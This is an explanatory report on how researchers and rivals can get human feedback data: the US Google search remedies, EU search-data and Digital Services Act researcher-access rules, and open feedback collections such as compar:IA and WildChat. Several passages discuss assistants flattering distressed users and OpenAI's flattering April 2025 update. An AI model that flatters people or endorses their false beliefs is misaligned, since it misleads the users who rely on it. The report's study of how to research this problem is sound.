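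These examples show that people preferred Google to the rivals that existed, but they can't show how good those rivals would have been with more data. Mehta accepted that Google had the best search engine and had innovated to build it, but found that the deals had also contributed significantly to its dominance. He thought the evidence was strong enough to justify ordering Google to share data, but not to sell its Chrome browser.

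### New limits on default deals

The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Final Judgment* (2025) took effect on 3 February 2026, apart from some administrative provisions that began earlier, and runs for six years. Google can still pay to be the default, but each contract must end within a year. This should make it easier for rivals to bid, because they will know when each default is available. Nielsen, by contrast, had staggered its contracts with Canadian grocery chains to make it harder for a newcomer to bid.

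The limits also cover the Gemini app and Google's other general-purpose AI products. Google's proposal would have let it refuse to license Google Maps to a phone maker that did not also install Gemini. Mehta rejected this because Google could have repeated with AI assistants what it had done with search. Google is also barred from paying a phone maker to keep a rival assistant off its phones. These rules bind only Google, so they do not affect OpenAI's arrangement with Apple.

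Mehta refused to ban the payments altogether. Apple might well have kept Google as the default even without payment, because it considered Google the best choice for its customers. Google would then have saved tens of billions of dollars, which it could have spent on extending its lead.

### What Google must share

Google has to share two kinds of data with approved competitors. One is information about its index, the database of web pages it draws results from. The other, which the court calls user-side data, records people's searches and what they did with the results.

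| Google must share | Google may keep |
|---|---|
| The web addresses in its index, when it first saw and last visited each page, a spam score and a device label | The pages it has copied |
| The queries, results and clicks behind Glue | Its algorithms and trained models |
| The queries and clicks behind RankEmbed | Scores that human raters gave to search results |
| | Training data for Gemini, and advertising data |

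Glue is a very large log of searches that records each query, the results Google showed, and whether the user clicked on or hovered over them. RankEmbed is an AI model that helps choose relevant pages even when they lack some of the words in the query. Google trained it on search logs and on scores from human raters.

Competitors will get the index data once, around the time the enforcers approve them. They will get the user-side data at least twice, and the court will decide exactly how many times. For both, they will pay the marginal cost, which is what Google spends to supply the extra data. Because data can be shared without being used up, that could be a tiny fraction of what the data is worth to them. Reddit, by contrast, can refuse to sell, and it reportedly gets about $60 million a year from Google for its posts.

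The price is low because Mehta wanted to take away an advantage that Google had gained partly by breaking the law. The same reasoning limits what data competitors can get. Google collected its click data partly through the illegal deals, but the government conceded that Google could keep the raters' scores to itself.

### Privacy and rare searches

The Justice Department and the states will choose the privacy safeguards with help from a Technical Committee of five independent experts. Google will then have up to six months to put them in place. Recipients must meet security standards and submit to regular audits. Judge Mehta still expected the data to contain highly sensitive information about individuals.

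The searches that would help rivals most are the hardest to anonymise. Millions of people search for "weather", but a question about a rare disease in a named village may identify the person who asked it. One solution is to release only queries that many people have typed. In Europe, Google left out any query that fewer than 30 signed-in users had entered over 13 months. DuckDuckGo, a small search engine, complained in 2024 that this removed about 99% of queries.

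Such percentages can mislead, because removing most of the distinct queries may not remove most of the searches. Suppose people make 100 searches, 60 for "weather" and 40 that are all different. A rule that drops every query typed only once would remove 40 of the 41 distinct queries, or about 98%, but only 40% of the searches. The loss would still matter a great deal to a rival, because it can probably answer "weather" already.

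### Who can qualify

To receive the data, a company must be an actual or potential competitor in general search, search advertising or AI products that answer questions on a wide range of subjects. It must also meet the security standards, pose no risk to national security, and show that it plans to invest and compete in or with the markets for general search or search advertising. The Justice Department and the states decide who qualifies, and recipients must reapply every year.

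At a hearing in October 2025, a Justice Department lawyer urged Mehta not to limit too tightly who could qualify, according to Courthouse News. Google wanted annual checks because a company might drop its plans to compete once it had the data. Mehta agreed with Google about the checks, and wrote in the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion* (2025) that established competitors such as Microsoft, DuckDuckGo and OpenAI should find the annual process easy.

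| Applicant | Likely result |
|---|---|
| A start-up with a chatbot that answers general questions | Could qualify if it has a credible plan to compete with search |
| A start-up that makes only a coding assistant | Would not qualify unless it planned to enter general search |
| A non-profit that runs a public search engine | Could qualify, since the definition does not require a profit motive |
| A university group that studies flattery | Would not qualify |

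A university could in theory launch a search engine and apply, but the licence would restrict how it used the data. Recipients may use the data only to serve people through a search engine, search advertising or a general AI product. They may not sell it or pass it on unless the Technical Committee or the court agrees.

The government worried that "serving" people might not include improving a product. Mehta said it did, as long as the purpose was to compete in the relevant markets. An approved laboratory could therefore train its assistant on the clicks, or use them to find out when the assistant gives bad medical advice. An independent group could not do the same research and publish the records so others could check it.

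A university might be able to get access to the data by working with an approved competitor. Mehta left room for recipients to share data in a joint venture, so a university that helped a small search engine improve its health results could ask for permission. Its case would be weaker if it only wanted to study the searches, because Mehta meant the data sharing to help companies compete with Google.

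The rules are stricter for search results that Google supplies ready-made. Approved competitors can buy these for five years, to answer up to 40% of their users' queries in the first year and a smaller share after that. Google must charge them no more than it charges any other customer for such results. Mehta agreed with Google that competitors should not train language models on these results, although they may train on the shared clicks.

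### Whether clicks are the kind of feedback alignment uses

Clicks on search results can serve as preference data. In 2002 the computer scientist Thorsten Joachims showed how to learn a ranking from them. He reasoned that a user who skips the first two results and opens the third probably preferred the third to the other two. That click gives two pairs of preferred and rejected results, and a program can learn from many such pairs to rank pages, much as a reward model learns to score answers.

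A click on a search result is less informative than a vote between two complete answers. People often click the first result because of its position, which Google chose. They also click before reading the page, so a click shows only that the result looked promising. If a woman searches "was I right to cut off my sister" and opens an article called "Why you owe your family nothing", her click doesn't show whether the article was helpful or was merely what she wanted to hear. If she returns to the results within seconds, she was probably disappointed, but her return doesn't show whether she would have preferred a kinder answer or a more honest one.

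The raters' scores are closer to what developers buy from annotation vendors, because a person has looked at a result and judged its quality. Google is allowed to keep these scores, so competitors will get a vast amount of weak feedback but not the smaller set of deliberate judgements that Google used alongside it.

The government had also asked for the user data that Google uses to train its generative AI models. Mehta found little evidence that Google used such data for Gemini, or that the data gave Gemini an advantage over other chatbots. Google had considered using clicks and queries in Gemini's initial training but decided that the benefit would not justify the cost. This is evidence that having the most search data does not guarantee a company the best assistant.

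The judgment also suggests that, before a court ordered a laboratory to share conversation logs, a plaintiff would have to link the logs to an illegal arrangement and show that they gave the laboratory a real advantage. xAI may be able to say how many prompts the iPhone sent to OpenAI, but it would need separate evidence that those prompts improved ChatGPT.

### Google's appeal

Google appealed in January 2026. It argues that Apple and Mozilla chose the better product, that its contracts left them free to promote rivals, and that Mehta used the wrong legal test. MediaPost's *Google Pushes Court To Reverse Search Monopoly Verdict* (2026) reports that Google repeated its argument that it competed fairly in a filing in October 2026.

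Much depends on treating the deals together. According to Google's brief, 28% of American searches went through the Safari and Firefox browsers and 19% through Android devices. The combined 47% is above the 30 to 40% that courts usually look for in exclusive contracts, but neither the browser deals nor the Android deals reach that range alone. If Google persuades the appeals court that either group was lawful, the whole ruling could be at risk.

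Google also says that Mehta never measured how much of its lead came from the deals. He replied that the law did not require an exact figure. He was probably right that such a figure would be hard to produce, since the deals brought in data, the data improved the search engine, and a better search engine made partners more willing to sign. But without even a rough estimate, it is hard to tell how much data Google should share to remove its illegal advantage without also losing what it earned fairly.

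Google argues against sharing data with AI companies on the grounds that generative AI products did not exist during the conduct at issue, so its deals could not have harmed them. It also points out that Mehta called the market for these products highly competitive. OpenAI is an especially awkward example because it could receive Google's data under the order while already leading a neighbouring market. In December 2024, it estimated its share of the American chatbot market at about 85%.

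Mehta answers that the remedy is meant to restore competition in search, not to compensate the companies Google harmed. People increasingly ask chatbots questions they used to type into Google, so a chatbot may now be the most serious threat to Google's monopoly. This is a good reason to let AI companies qualify for the data if they compete with search, but a weaker reason to help them improve parts of their assistants that have little to do with finding information.

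Google also warned that rivals would free-ride on its work. Suppose an improvement to its search engine costs Google 10 and earns it 15 if rivals can't copy it, but only 8 if they can. Google would not make the improvement if it expected rivals to copy it. Kevin Murphy, an economist who testified for Google, argued that repeated sharing would in this way reduce Google's incentive to innovate. Tasneem Chipty, who testified for the government, replied that stronger rivals would force Google to keep improving.

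Mehta reduced the risk by letting Google keep its models and ranking methods, so competitors still have to use the click data to build a good search engine themselves. This approach would work less well for paid preference data, because a laboratory may have spent most of its money on collecting the human preferences. If rivals could get that data at marginal cost, the laboratory might buy less of it.

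### The government's appeal and the outside briefs

The government has appealed too, because it thinks the remedies are too weak. MediaPost's *Google Search Remedies Too Weak, Feds Tell Appeals Court* (2026) reports that the government wants the appeals court to uphold the finding against Google but reverse the decision to let it keep paying Apple and others for default placement. The states say that without a ban on these payments, Google can use its illegal gains to buy future defaults, according to Law360's *States Ask DC Circ. To Ban Google From Paying To Be Default*.

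The Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against monopolies, filed a brief supporting the government in the appeal. Vaheesan, who works there, complains in *The Google Remedies Turn Landmark Verdicts Into a Whimper* (2026) that the court found Google had broken the law but left it with its main competitive advantages.

Smaller search companies disagreed in the outside briefs they filed with Mehta. DuckDuckGo supported the government's version of the final terms because it feared Google could refuse to supply results to a search engine with stronger privacy rules. Brave, which has its own index and sells search results to other companies, sided with Google on one point. It warned that independent suppliers could not match the price if Google had to sell ready-made results at marginal cost. Mehta agreed and tied the price of those results to what Google charges its other customers. Cheap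 access to a large company's data could harm small annotation vendors in the same way, even if it helped the researchers who buy from them.

### Whether the data has started to move

Google asked Mehta to pause the sharing requirements during the appeal. He refused because the request was premature. The licence terms, privacy safeguards and list of recipients were far from settled. Google has also objected that the enforcers' plans for carrying out the order go beyond what Mehta intended, according to Law360's *Google Says DOJ Overreaching With Proposed Antitrust Fixes*.

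Mehta expected the preparations to take about a year, which would put the first release of user data in early 2027, though disputes over the safeguards could delay it. The Justice Department and Google jointly asked the appeals court to give the case priority and hear arguments as early as 9 December 2026, according to Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal*. If Google wins on the main finding, competitors may never receive the data. If it wins only its challenge to sharing data with AI companies, search engines could still get the data but OpenAI might not.

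### The European duty to share search data

European law imposes a similar duty without a finding that Google did anything illegal. Article 6(11) of the Digital Markets Act requires the operator of a very large search engine to give rival search engines access to data on rankings, queries, clicks and views. The operator must offer fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory terms and anonymise any personal data. Google has had to comply since March 2024, but rivals said its anonymised dataset was of little use. In January 2026 the European Commission began a formal process to specify what Google had to do.

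Rijo (2026) reports in *Google loses fight to strip 90%+ of unique queries* that the Commission's resulting decision rejected an anonymisation method that would have removed more than 90% of distinct queries. The decision also required Google to include the user's region, usually an area of 150,000 to 800,000 people. This could help a rival learn that people searching for "tram times" in Lyon and Leipzig want different pages, without revealing anyone's street.

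| | United States | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| Who can receive the data | Approved competitors, including some AI companies | Rival search engines and AI chatbots |
| User data | Searches and clicks behind two ranking systems | Daily search records with regional location |
| Price | Marginal cost | Based on cost |
| Duration | Six-year judgment | Five years of access |
| Start | After Google puts privacy safeguards in place | January 2027 |

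The Commission had to decide whether chatbots counted as search engines. The law defines a search engine as a service that lets people search, in principle, all websites and returns results in any format. A chatbot that looks up web pages before answering fits that definition fairly well, but one that answers only from its training fits it poorly. A university that only wants to study searches does not operate a search engine, so it would have to use the EU's separate access rules for researchers.

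European recipients will have to pass external audits, but Google will not, according to *Google faces no external audit on EU search data, DuckDuckGo says* (Rijo, 2026). DuckDuckGo asks who will check Google's figures for its costs and for how much data its privacy filter removes. If Google overstated its costs, rivals could pay too much, and if it understated how much the filter removed, they could pay for less useful data than they expected. In the United States, the Technical Committee can inspect Google's documents, systems and source code. Its members, who may include experts in AI and behavioural science, have the best view of the data of any independent researchers, but they must keep what they learn confidential.

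## The EU right of researchers to platform data

The orders against Google give data to competitors but not to universities. Article 40 of the Digital Services Act, a 2022 EU law on the dangers of online services, gives researchers a right to data from the largest platforms and search engines. Applicants must be independent of commercial interests, so a rival laboratory cannot use this right. From January 2027, the right will cover ChatGPT and Reddit. It is still largely untested. By mid-September 2026, more than ten months after researchers could first apply for companies' internal data, regulators had not approved any applications.

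### Public and non-public data

Researchers apply directly to the company for publicly visible data, such as posts and comments, and the company must provide it without undue delay. Researchers must disclose their funding, keep the data secure and show that they need it. They don't have to work at a university, so Article 40 will let some safety non-profits request Reddit posts without the university partner that Reddit's own programme requires.

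For data that only the company can see, a national regulator must approve the project, and the researchers must belong to a research organisation, usually a university or a non-profit that exists mainly to do research. A small company would therefore rarely qualify. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/2050* (2025), which sets out the procedure, gives examples of data researchers can request, including records of what individual users saw and did, and the results of A/B tests, in which a company shows different versions of a feature to different users. Conversation logs are not among the examples, but the list is not meant to be complete.

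Reddit comments and their scores are public, but the record of which comments each voter saw is not. With that record, researchers could measure how much higher early comments score because more people see them. Stanford researchers could only work around this distortion when they built the Reddit preference dataset.

According to the European Commission's *What is the Digital Services Act (DSA)?*, researchers who receive public data must use it solely to study systemic risks in the EU. These risks include illegal content, interference in elections, and harm to children or to people's mental well-being. The same limit applies to non-public data, so nobody could use Article 40 to build a general collection of Reddit votes for training assistants.

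### From application to access

*If at first you don't succeed* (Goanta and Iamnitchi, 2026) describes one of the first applications for non-public data. Their team of two computer scientists and a legal scholar, from two Dutch universities, wanted to know whether paid influencers and live streams on TikTok had unfairly promoted candidates in Romania's 2024 presidential election. They applied on 28 October 2025, the day the EU's application website opened.

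Each EU country has a Digital Services Coordinator, the regulator that handles these applications. The team applied to the Dutch coordinator, which could only give an opinion. Ireland's coordinator, Coimisiún na Meán, was responsible for the decision because TikTok has its European base in Ireland. A coordinator checks who the applicants work for, who funds them, whether they can protect the data and whether the study needs it. It has 80 working days to decide, but can take longer if it gives reasons.

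The Irish regulator refused the application in February 2026, finding that it failed five of seven conditions. The researchers worked full time at universities but had not proved it, because their documents were not in an official language of the Irish authority. They had also written too little about their independence, data security, the data and period they needed, and how they would publish results without exposing personal information.

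Goanta and Iamnitchi accept much of the blame. They had prepared their application like a grant proposal, and now advise universities to treat applications as a legal procedure and involve lawyers, data protection officers and security staff from the start. A large university has such staff, but a five-person safety non-profit probably does not. A team that wants to compare two platforms must also apply separately for each.

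If the application had succeeded, the coordinator would have sent TikTok a "reasoned request", which sets out what data the company must provide, how, and between which dates. TikTok would then have had 15 days to ask for changes, but only on the grounds that it did not have the data or that giving access would seriously endanger its service's security or confidential information such as trade secrets. Under the delegated regulation, commercial considerations can justify stricter conditions but not an automatic refusal. This puts researchers in a much stronger position than when they negotiate a licence, since a company selling data can turn them down for any reason.

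The coordinator has another 15 days to decide on the company's objections. If the company disagrees with the decision, it can request mediation, which it must pay for, but the coordinator may decline the request. Mediation can add 65 working days, including the time to request it and find a mediator. If every stage took the full time allowed, researchers would wait about 33 weeks for access. Companies can also go to court, which could take much longer.

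The coordinator decides whether researchers receive a copy of the data or must work in a secure environment run by the company or a third party. In a secure environment, each researcher has a personal login and the operator records what they open. The operator must prevent unauthorised copying and provide enough computing power for the project. The company cannot forbid standard analytical tools or set its own deletion schedule unless the reasoned request allows it.

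Researchers must publish their results free of charge, but they usually cannot publish the data. Another team that wants to check the work would have to apply for the data itself. The coordinator publishes a summary of each request, so the second team could copy the first team's, but users may have deleted some of the data in the meantime. Goanta and Iamnitchi add that ordinary academic publication may not suit the most sensitive findings. That would make Article 40 less attractive to academics, whose careers depend on publishing.

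### Which holders of feedback data are covered

Article 40 applies only to services that the European Commission has designated as very large, which generally means they have at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, or about a tenth of the population. The Commission added ChatGPT, Reddit and the gaming platform Roblox to the list on 31 August 2026. According to Pinsent Masons' *ChatGPT designated as ‘very large online search engine’ in the EU*, ChatGPT was the first generative AI service on the list, which now has 28 entries. Peers's guide *Digital Services Act* (2026), updated in October, mentions no later additions.

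| Holder of feedback data | Does Article 40 apply? |
|---|---|
| Reddit | Yes, from January 2027 |
| ChatGPT | Yes, from January 2027, at least for its search function |
| Grok, within X | Probably, because it already applies to X |
| Meta AI, within Facebook and Instagram | Probably, because it already applies to both |
| Claude and the Gemini app | No |
| Arena | No |
| Annotation vendors such as Scale AI | No, because they are not platforms or search engines |

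The law has no category for AI assistants, so the Commission designated ChatGPT as a search engine. OpenAI had reported about 159 million monthly users of ChatGPT's search function in the EU, more than three times the threshold for designation. But many conversations involve no web search. For example, someone who asks ChatGPT whether to leave her husband may well get an answer from the model alone.

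It is unclear whether Article 40 covers such a conversation. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, point out that the Commission designated Snapchat for its social network, not its messaging service. By that reasoning, ChatGPT's ordinary chat function might not be covered. They also note, as an argument for including it, that the law requires companies to assess risks from a service's "related systems", which could include the chat function. This argument is stronger because the same model writes both kinds of answer, but OpenAI has a strong incentive to contest it.

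The Commission has said that AI models could come under the law as part of a service it has already designated. A Commission source later told Agence Europe that the conclusion about ChatGPT would have been different if it had been built into a social network, as Grok is into X. If so, researchers could ask X for Grok's conversations with its users now, while Anthropic would not have to give them any data from Claude until Claude reached the user threshold and the Commission designated it.

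### What has happened since October 2025

Researchers have applied far less often than they expected to. In a 2025 survey by Ireland's regulator, 103 researchers planned a total of 602 applications for non-public data in the first year, according to the law firm Mason Hayes & Curran. At that pace, coordinators would have received more than 300 by mid-May 2026. They had received 49, according to the European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026). The heavy paperwork may have deterred some researchers, and others may have been waiting to see how the first cases went.

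A Commission official told MLex that no applicant had obtained data by then. In September, Katrin Weller of the German research institute GESIS said in a lecture that regulators had still approved none of the applications, according to *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act* (Bruns, 2026). She said coordinators went through several rounds of questions with applicants before considering approval.

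These delays came from regulators and applicants, since companies can object only after a coordinator has approved a request. Nobody yet knows how hard OpenAI or Google would contest an approved request. But companies have made applications harder to write. They must publish catalogues of the data they hold, but Weller called the existing ones superficial, so researchers often have to guess what to ask for.

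In the first week of the new rules, the Berlin non-profit AlgorithmWatch requested data on how many people still visit websites after a Google search and how many just read Google's AI summary. The request is still pending. The data would also interest Reddit, which loses visitors to those summaries.

The Commission has been tougher about public data. In December 2025 it fined X €120 million, including €40 million for blocking researchers' access, according to Eunews (2025). Pingen explains in *EU Fines X €120 Million in First DSA Non-Compliance Decision* that X's terms forbade independent collection of public posts, for instance by scraping, and that its official procedure put further obstacles in researchers' way. The Commission has also accepted commitments from the shopping site AliExpress, and in October 2025 it reached a preliminary view that Meta and TikTok had made public data too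 hard for researchers to get.

The decision on X could help people who study Reddit. In the United States, Reddit is trying to enforce its terms against companies that scrape its posts. In the EU, from January, it will risk a fine of up to 6% of its worldwide revenue if it uses similar terms to keep out eligible researchers. Reddit's plan to require a login for most content may cause a dispute about which posts are public, and Weller noted that platforms already disagree about this.

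### A study of flattery and distress

Suppose a university wants to study whether ChatGPT flatters users in distress, and applies for data in January 2027. The topic fits the law well, because the European Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act* lists mental well-being among the risks these services must assess. A study of whether ChatGPT overpraises bad poems would have a much weaker claim to the data, although both studies might examine the same fault in the same reward model.

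Anthropic's researchers found a severe risk of distorted beliefs in about one Claude conversation in 1,300. If the cases this team wanted were equally rare, a random sample of 20,000 conversations would contain about 15 of them, and the team would need about 650,000 conversations to find 500. The coordinator must check that a request is proportionate, and might well object to opening that many private conversations to find so few cases.

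OpenAI could select the conversations itself, but the researchers would then depend on the company's definition of distress. They would do better to run their own classifier in the secure environment and read only the conversations it flags, though they would still have to justify processing the rest.

Unlike the logs that Moore and colleagues collected from 19 volunteers, such a sample would not legally require each user's consent, so the team could estimate how common flattery is among all distressed users, including people who would never donate their chats. The sample could also include people who had refused to let OpenAI train on their conversations, whom the company left out of its own study of ChatGPT use. None of these people would have agreed to let a stranger read about their divorce or illness, so there is a good case for strict security.

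| What the team might request | Likely result |
|---|---|
| Conversations in which ChatGPT searched the web | A strong claim |
| Other conversations | Depends on whether the designation covers the chat function |
| Thumbs ratings on those conversations | A good claim, if the conversations themselves are covered |
| Results of A/B tests on new versions | A good claim, probably with strict confidentiality |
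| Preference data from annotation vendors | Doubtful, because OpenAI would call it a trade secret |
| Chats that OpenAI has permanently deleted | Nothing, because the company no longer has them |
| Claude conversations, for comparison | Nothing, because Article 40 does not cover Claude |

The A/B tests could be the most valuable item. A university with the test results and ratings for a later update could independently check an explanation like the one OpenAI gave for its flattering update of April 2025. But if access took the full 33 weeks, OpenAI might have replaced the model by then.

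The researchers could probably train a model on the data, as long as the training served the study. For example, they might fit a reward model to users' ratings and test whether it gives higher scores to answers that endorse a distressed person's false beliefs. The delegated regulation does not forbid this, and the secure environment must have enough computing power for the approved project. The team would have to explain in its application why counting ratings was not enough, and the coordinator could still set limits.

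Taking the reward model out of the secure environment would be harder, because a model can memorise pieces of the private conversations it was trained on. The coordinator would probably let the team publish the model's scores but not its weights, so other laboratories could not run it.

The team might also train a small assistant inside the environment to see whether giving less weight to thumbs ratings reduces flattery. Article 40 allows research into whether a company's safeguards work, so this experiment could qualify if OpenAI had adopted the lower weighting as a safeguard. Using the conversations to build a better assistant for the public would not qualify, even if a non-profit gave the assistant away.

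## Open collections: compar:IA and volunteer datasets

Researchers who obtain data under Article 40 usually cannot publish it. Open collections avoid this problem because people contribute on the understanding that anyone may download the results. The French government runs one through compar:IA, a website for comparing AI models. By February 2026 it had gathered over 600,000 prompts and 250,000 votes, with about 89% of the data in French, and outsiders can read most of what it collects. Arena reported 82 million votes in June 2026 but lets outsiders read very little of its data.

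### How compar:IA collects and releases votes

compar:IA opened in October 2024. A visitor ticks a box to allow reuse of her data, then compares answers from two anonymous models, as on Arena. She can carry on the conversation, react to single answers or vote on the whole exchange, and the site afterwards estimates how much energy the models used. She does not need an account. Termignon, Zilinskas and colleagues (2026), in *compar:IA*, a paper by the team behind the site, count 104 available models, 29 of them proprietary.

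The site doesn't ask for names or email addresses, but people may type them anyway. Before publication, a language model checks every conversation for personal details. If it finds any, the team leaves out the entire conversation and its votes, which removes about 5% of conversations. The team considered blacking out only the personal details, but judged that too much could slip through or become distorted. Anyone who spots a mistake can report it on a public form.

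Some personal data will still get through. Suppose the filter removes 20,000 of 400,000 conversations, and these are 95% of the ones that contain personal details. About 1,050 conversations with personal details would remain in the published set. The filter also removes some of the material that safety researchers most need, since a user who describes a family crisis is more likely to include identifying details than one who asks about photosynthesis.

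The data carries the Etalab 2.0 licence, the French state's standard open licence, which allows reuse and sharing with attribution. But answers from proprietary models, and from some models with public weights, are available only for analysis and evaluation. A university can study whether voters rewarded flattery from any model on the site, but it can train a reward model on a vote only if both answers are unrestricted. If the site chose evenly among its 104 models, about 52% of pairs would contain no proprietary model, and the restrictions on some models with public weights would reduce that share further.

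A newer count from the French Ministry of Culture lists over 675,000 paired responses, about 208,000 preferences and more than 115 models. It has fewer preferences than the February total because it covers only published data in French.

### Who pays and who uses the data

The ministry and DINUM, the French government's digital agency, fund the project. Google, Microsoft and three other companies at first donated credits for running the models. The project now pays for the computing itself, so it no longer depends on donations from companies whose models it ranks.

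By February 2026, 778 people had requested the data on Hugging Face, a website for sharing models and datasets. The French open-data portal lets people download it without requesting access, so nobody knows how many people have used it. The team surveyed those who had requested access, but only 25 replied. Seventeen were academics or other researchers and five represented companies. Eight said they used the data mostly for training models, six for research and five for evaluation.

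### Four other open collections

OpenAssistant was a volunteer attempt to build an open alternative to ChatGPT. Its contributors wrote questions, played the part of the assistant and ranked one another's answers (Kilcher, von Rütte and colleagues, *OpenAssistant Conversations*, 2023). WildChat contains conversations but no votes. Zhao, Ren and colleagues (*WildChat*, 2024) collected the conversations by offering free access to OpenAI's models to people who agreed to publish their chats.

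The other two collections paid their contributors. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024) links each rating to the rater's detailed, pseudonymous profile and includes samples that match the British and American censuses. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) introduced Meta's Community Alignment, which covers the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India.

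| | OpenAssistant | WildChat | PRISM | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contributors | Over 13,500 volunteers | Users of a free chatbot | 1,500 paid crowdworkers | 3,603 paid annotators |
| Size | 161,443 messages and 461,292 ratings | 1.04 million conversations at first, later 4.8 million | 27,172 comparisons | 233,319 comparisons |
| Date | 2023 | 2023–2025 | 2024 | 2025 |
| Consent | Volunteers knew the data would be public | Users agreed twice before chatting | Participants agreed to join a study | Annotators accepted paid work |
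| Licence | Permissive | At first the Allen Institute's own, now open with attribution | Open for people's text, non-commercial for models' answers | Released as open source |
| Still growing? | No, closed in October 2023 | Latest data from July 2025 | No, a single study | No, a single release |

Few universities could have afforded to collect the Community Alignment dataset. Meta paid annotators $28 to $90 an hour, depending on their education and country. If each comparison took five minutes, pay alone would have cost between $0.5 million and $1.7 million. Researchers can now use the dataset for free, but they had no say in which questions Meta asked.

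### Comparing them with Arena's 82 million votes

Arena's total is 328 times compar:IA's. But Arena's July 2025 release, its largest with full conversations, had 140,000 votes, fewer than compar:IA has published.

The gap is wider in French. Termignon and colleagues cite a 1.5% share for French in LMSYS-Chat-1M, the earlier release from Arena's founders. If that share held across Arena, the company would have about 1.2 million French votes, nearly five times as many as compar:IA, but Arena's July 2025 release would contain only about 2,100. Arena could then study French speakers better than anyone else, while an outside researcher would be far better off using compar:IA than Arena's release.

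A count of conversations can also include a lot of material of little use. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026), a study of how people's chatbot use changes over time, excluded 3,099 internet addresses in WildChat that accounted for 677,000 conversations, or about 218 each. The remaining addresses averaged 1.4. The later data still had huge spikes of activity that did not look like conversation, so the researchers used nothing from September 2024 onwards.

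The mix of contributors also matters. In a survey of OpenAssistant's volunteers, 89.1% identified as male and the median age was 26, though only 270 people answered and they came from the project's chat server. compar:IA is popular in schools, and science and education together account for 32% of its prompts. It collects no information about age or occupation, so researchers cannot correct for who uses it. PRISM has about a tenth as many comparisons as compar:IA has votes, but it is better for studying whether older and younger people want different things from an assistant.

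Community Alignment also makes disagreement easier to study than PRISM, which has only one annotator for each prompt. In Community Alignment, at least ten people judged the answers to each of 2,582 prompts, and annotators explained their choice in 44% of all comparisons.

Even a representative group of voters can only choose among the answers they see. Zhang and colleagues describe someone who tells a chatbot she is struggling with a loss. She may want a reply that draws on her faith, but if all the answers are secular, she cannot vote for one. The team tested 21 models on everyday questions and classified their answers with a scheme from the World Values Survey. On average, only 15% of sets of four answers from the same model included at least one that leaned towards traditional values. When the team asked the model to write four answers that represented diverse values, the figure rose to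 60%.

At those rates, 25,000 votes on deliberately varied answers would include as many chances to choose a traditional one as 100,000 votes on ordinary answers. Zhang and colleagues also trained models on both kinds of answers, using PRISM's prompts. Models fine-tuned on varied answers moved towards the desired values in roughly 70–90% of comparisons, while those fine-tuned on ordinary answers did so barely more often than chance. GPT-4o both picked the preferred answers and graded the trained models, so the experiment shows what a model could learn from votes on each kind of answer, not what real voters would choose. Meta's team used the finding to design Community Alignment. compar:IA and Arena get variety only from pairing two different models, and in the experiment even answers drawn from 21 models did not help much.

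### What keeps a collection going

*The future of open human feedback* (Don-Yehiya, Burtenshaw and colleagues, 2025) draws on open-source software, citizen science and other collaborative projects for ways to build an open alternative to the laboratories' private feedback. Its proposal centres on specialised models that would improve with their users' feedback, which would also go into a general pool that anyone could use.

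A tenants' association, for example, might run a free assistant that answers questions about housing law, and it would have a reason to maintain it. A tenant would have a reason to correct the assistant's mistake about notice periods because she would get better advice the next time, and a university could study her correction along with everyone else's.

compar:IA gives voters a weaker reason to contribute. A visitor receives her two answers whether or not she votes, and one vote will not noticeably improve either model. The site's 300,000 visitors had left 250,000 votes by February 2026, fewer than one each. OpenAssistant offered points and leaderboards, but a small number of enthusiasts still did much of the work.

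Volunteers also need to keep contributing, because old feedback loses value as models change. About 76% of the conversations in WildChat's first release were with versions of GPT-3.5, whose mistakes are a poor guide to those of a current assistant. Votes are most useful to a developer when they are on answers its own model has just written. OpenAssistant lacked such votes from the start, because its volunteers ranked answers that other people had written. Training against the resulting reward model helped on some tests but not others, and Kilcher and colleagues suspect that the mismatch between human-written and model-written answers was part of the reason. Users' questions stay useful longer than votes, because people will keep asking things like how to tell their parents about a divorce after today's models are obsolete.

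OpenAssistant came closest to what Don-Yehiya and colleagues later proposed. It let people chat with assistants trained on its volunteers' work. It closed within a year of launching because its organisers could no longer justify the effort of running the servers and moderation teams, according to Willison in *OpenAssistant is Completed*. Other developers had trained on the data by then, but that did not pay for the moderators. LAION, the German non-profit behind the project, published a final dataset. WildChat also ran short of money, which stopped its GPT-4 service from July to October 2023. A shared pool therefore needs steady funding as well as willing users.

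Public funding has solved this problem for compar:IA so far, although a new government could end that funding. The project also has a new source of votes in PIX, a national platform that teaches and certifies digital skills. Termignon and colleagues expect more than 1.5 million students to use compar:IA through PIX in 2026. If one in ten cast a single vote, they would add 150,000 votes, more than half the February total. But these votes would come from people doing coursework, which might make the collection less representative as it grew.

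compar:IA is also expanding abroad. The Digital Public Goods Alliance, which recognised it as a digital public good in November 2025, lists Denmark, Sweden and Lithuania as the next countries. The team wants tens of thousands of prompts and votes in each new language, and eventually plans to share control of the project with its partners. This would make it less dependent on France. It would not test the central idea of Don-Yehiya and colleagues, because compar:IA gathers votes on other organisations' models and leaves it to them to make improvements. The team has suggested separate sites for professions such as public administration, which might come closer if the people who voted also used the models that learned from them.

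### Personal data in public chats

WildChat's creators used software to remove names, phone numbers and similar details in ten languages. *AI Fiction in the Wild* (2026) reports that other researchers still found and reported personal information in the release, and that the creators then took steps to remove it. They could not remove it from copies people had already downloaded.

Linking a person's conversations might also reveal who they are, as happened with AOL's linked searches. WildChat replaces each internet address with a code, but the same address always gets the same code, and the release includes browser and language settings. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that researchers could use these to connect one person's chats. Researchers also have good reasons to link chats. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* did so to follow people's habits over time, and a study of whether flattery changes someone's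 beliefs would need to as well. compar:IA keeps only short-lived session codes, which protects its users better but rules out such studies.

Publication also affects what people type, but not always in the same direction. Termignon and colleagues think compar:IA's users avoid confidential questions because they know others may read them. WildChat's users were often less cautious. More than 10% of their messages triggered at least one of two filters for toxic content, and most of those that OpenAI's filter flagged were sexual. *Trust No Bot* (2024) suggests that free access without an account may have attracted people with sensitive or forbidden requests.

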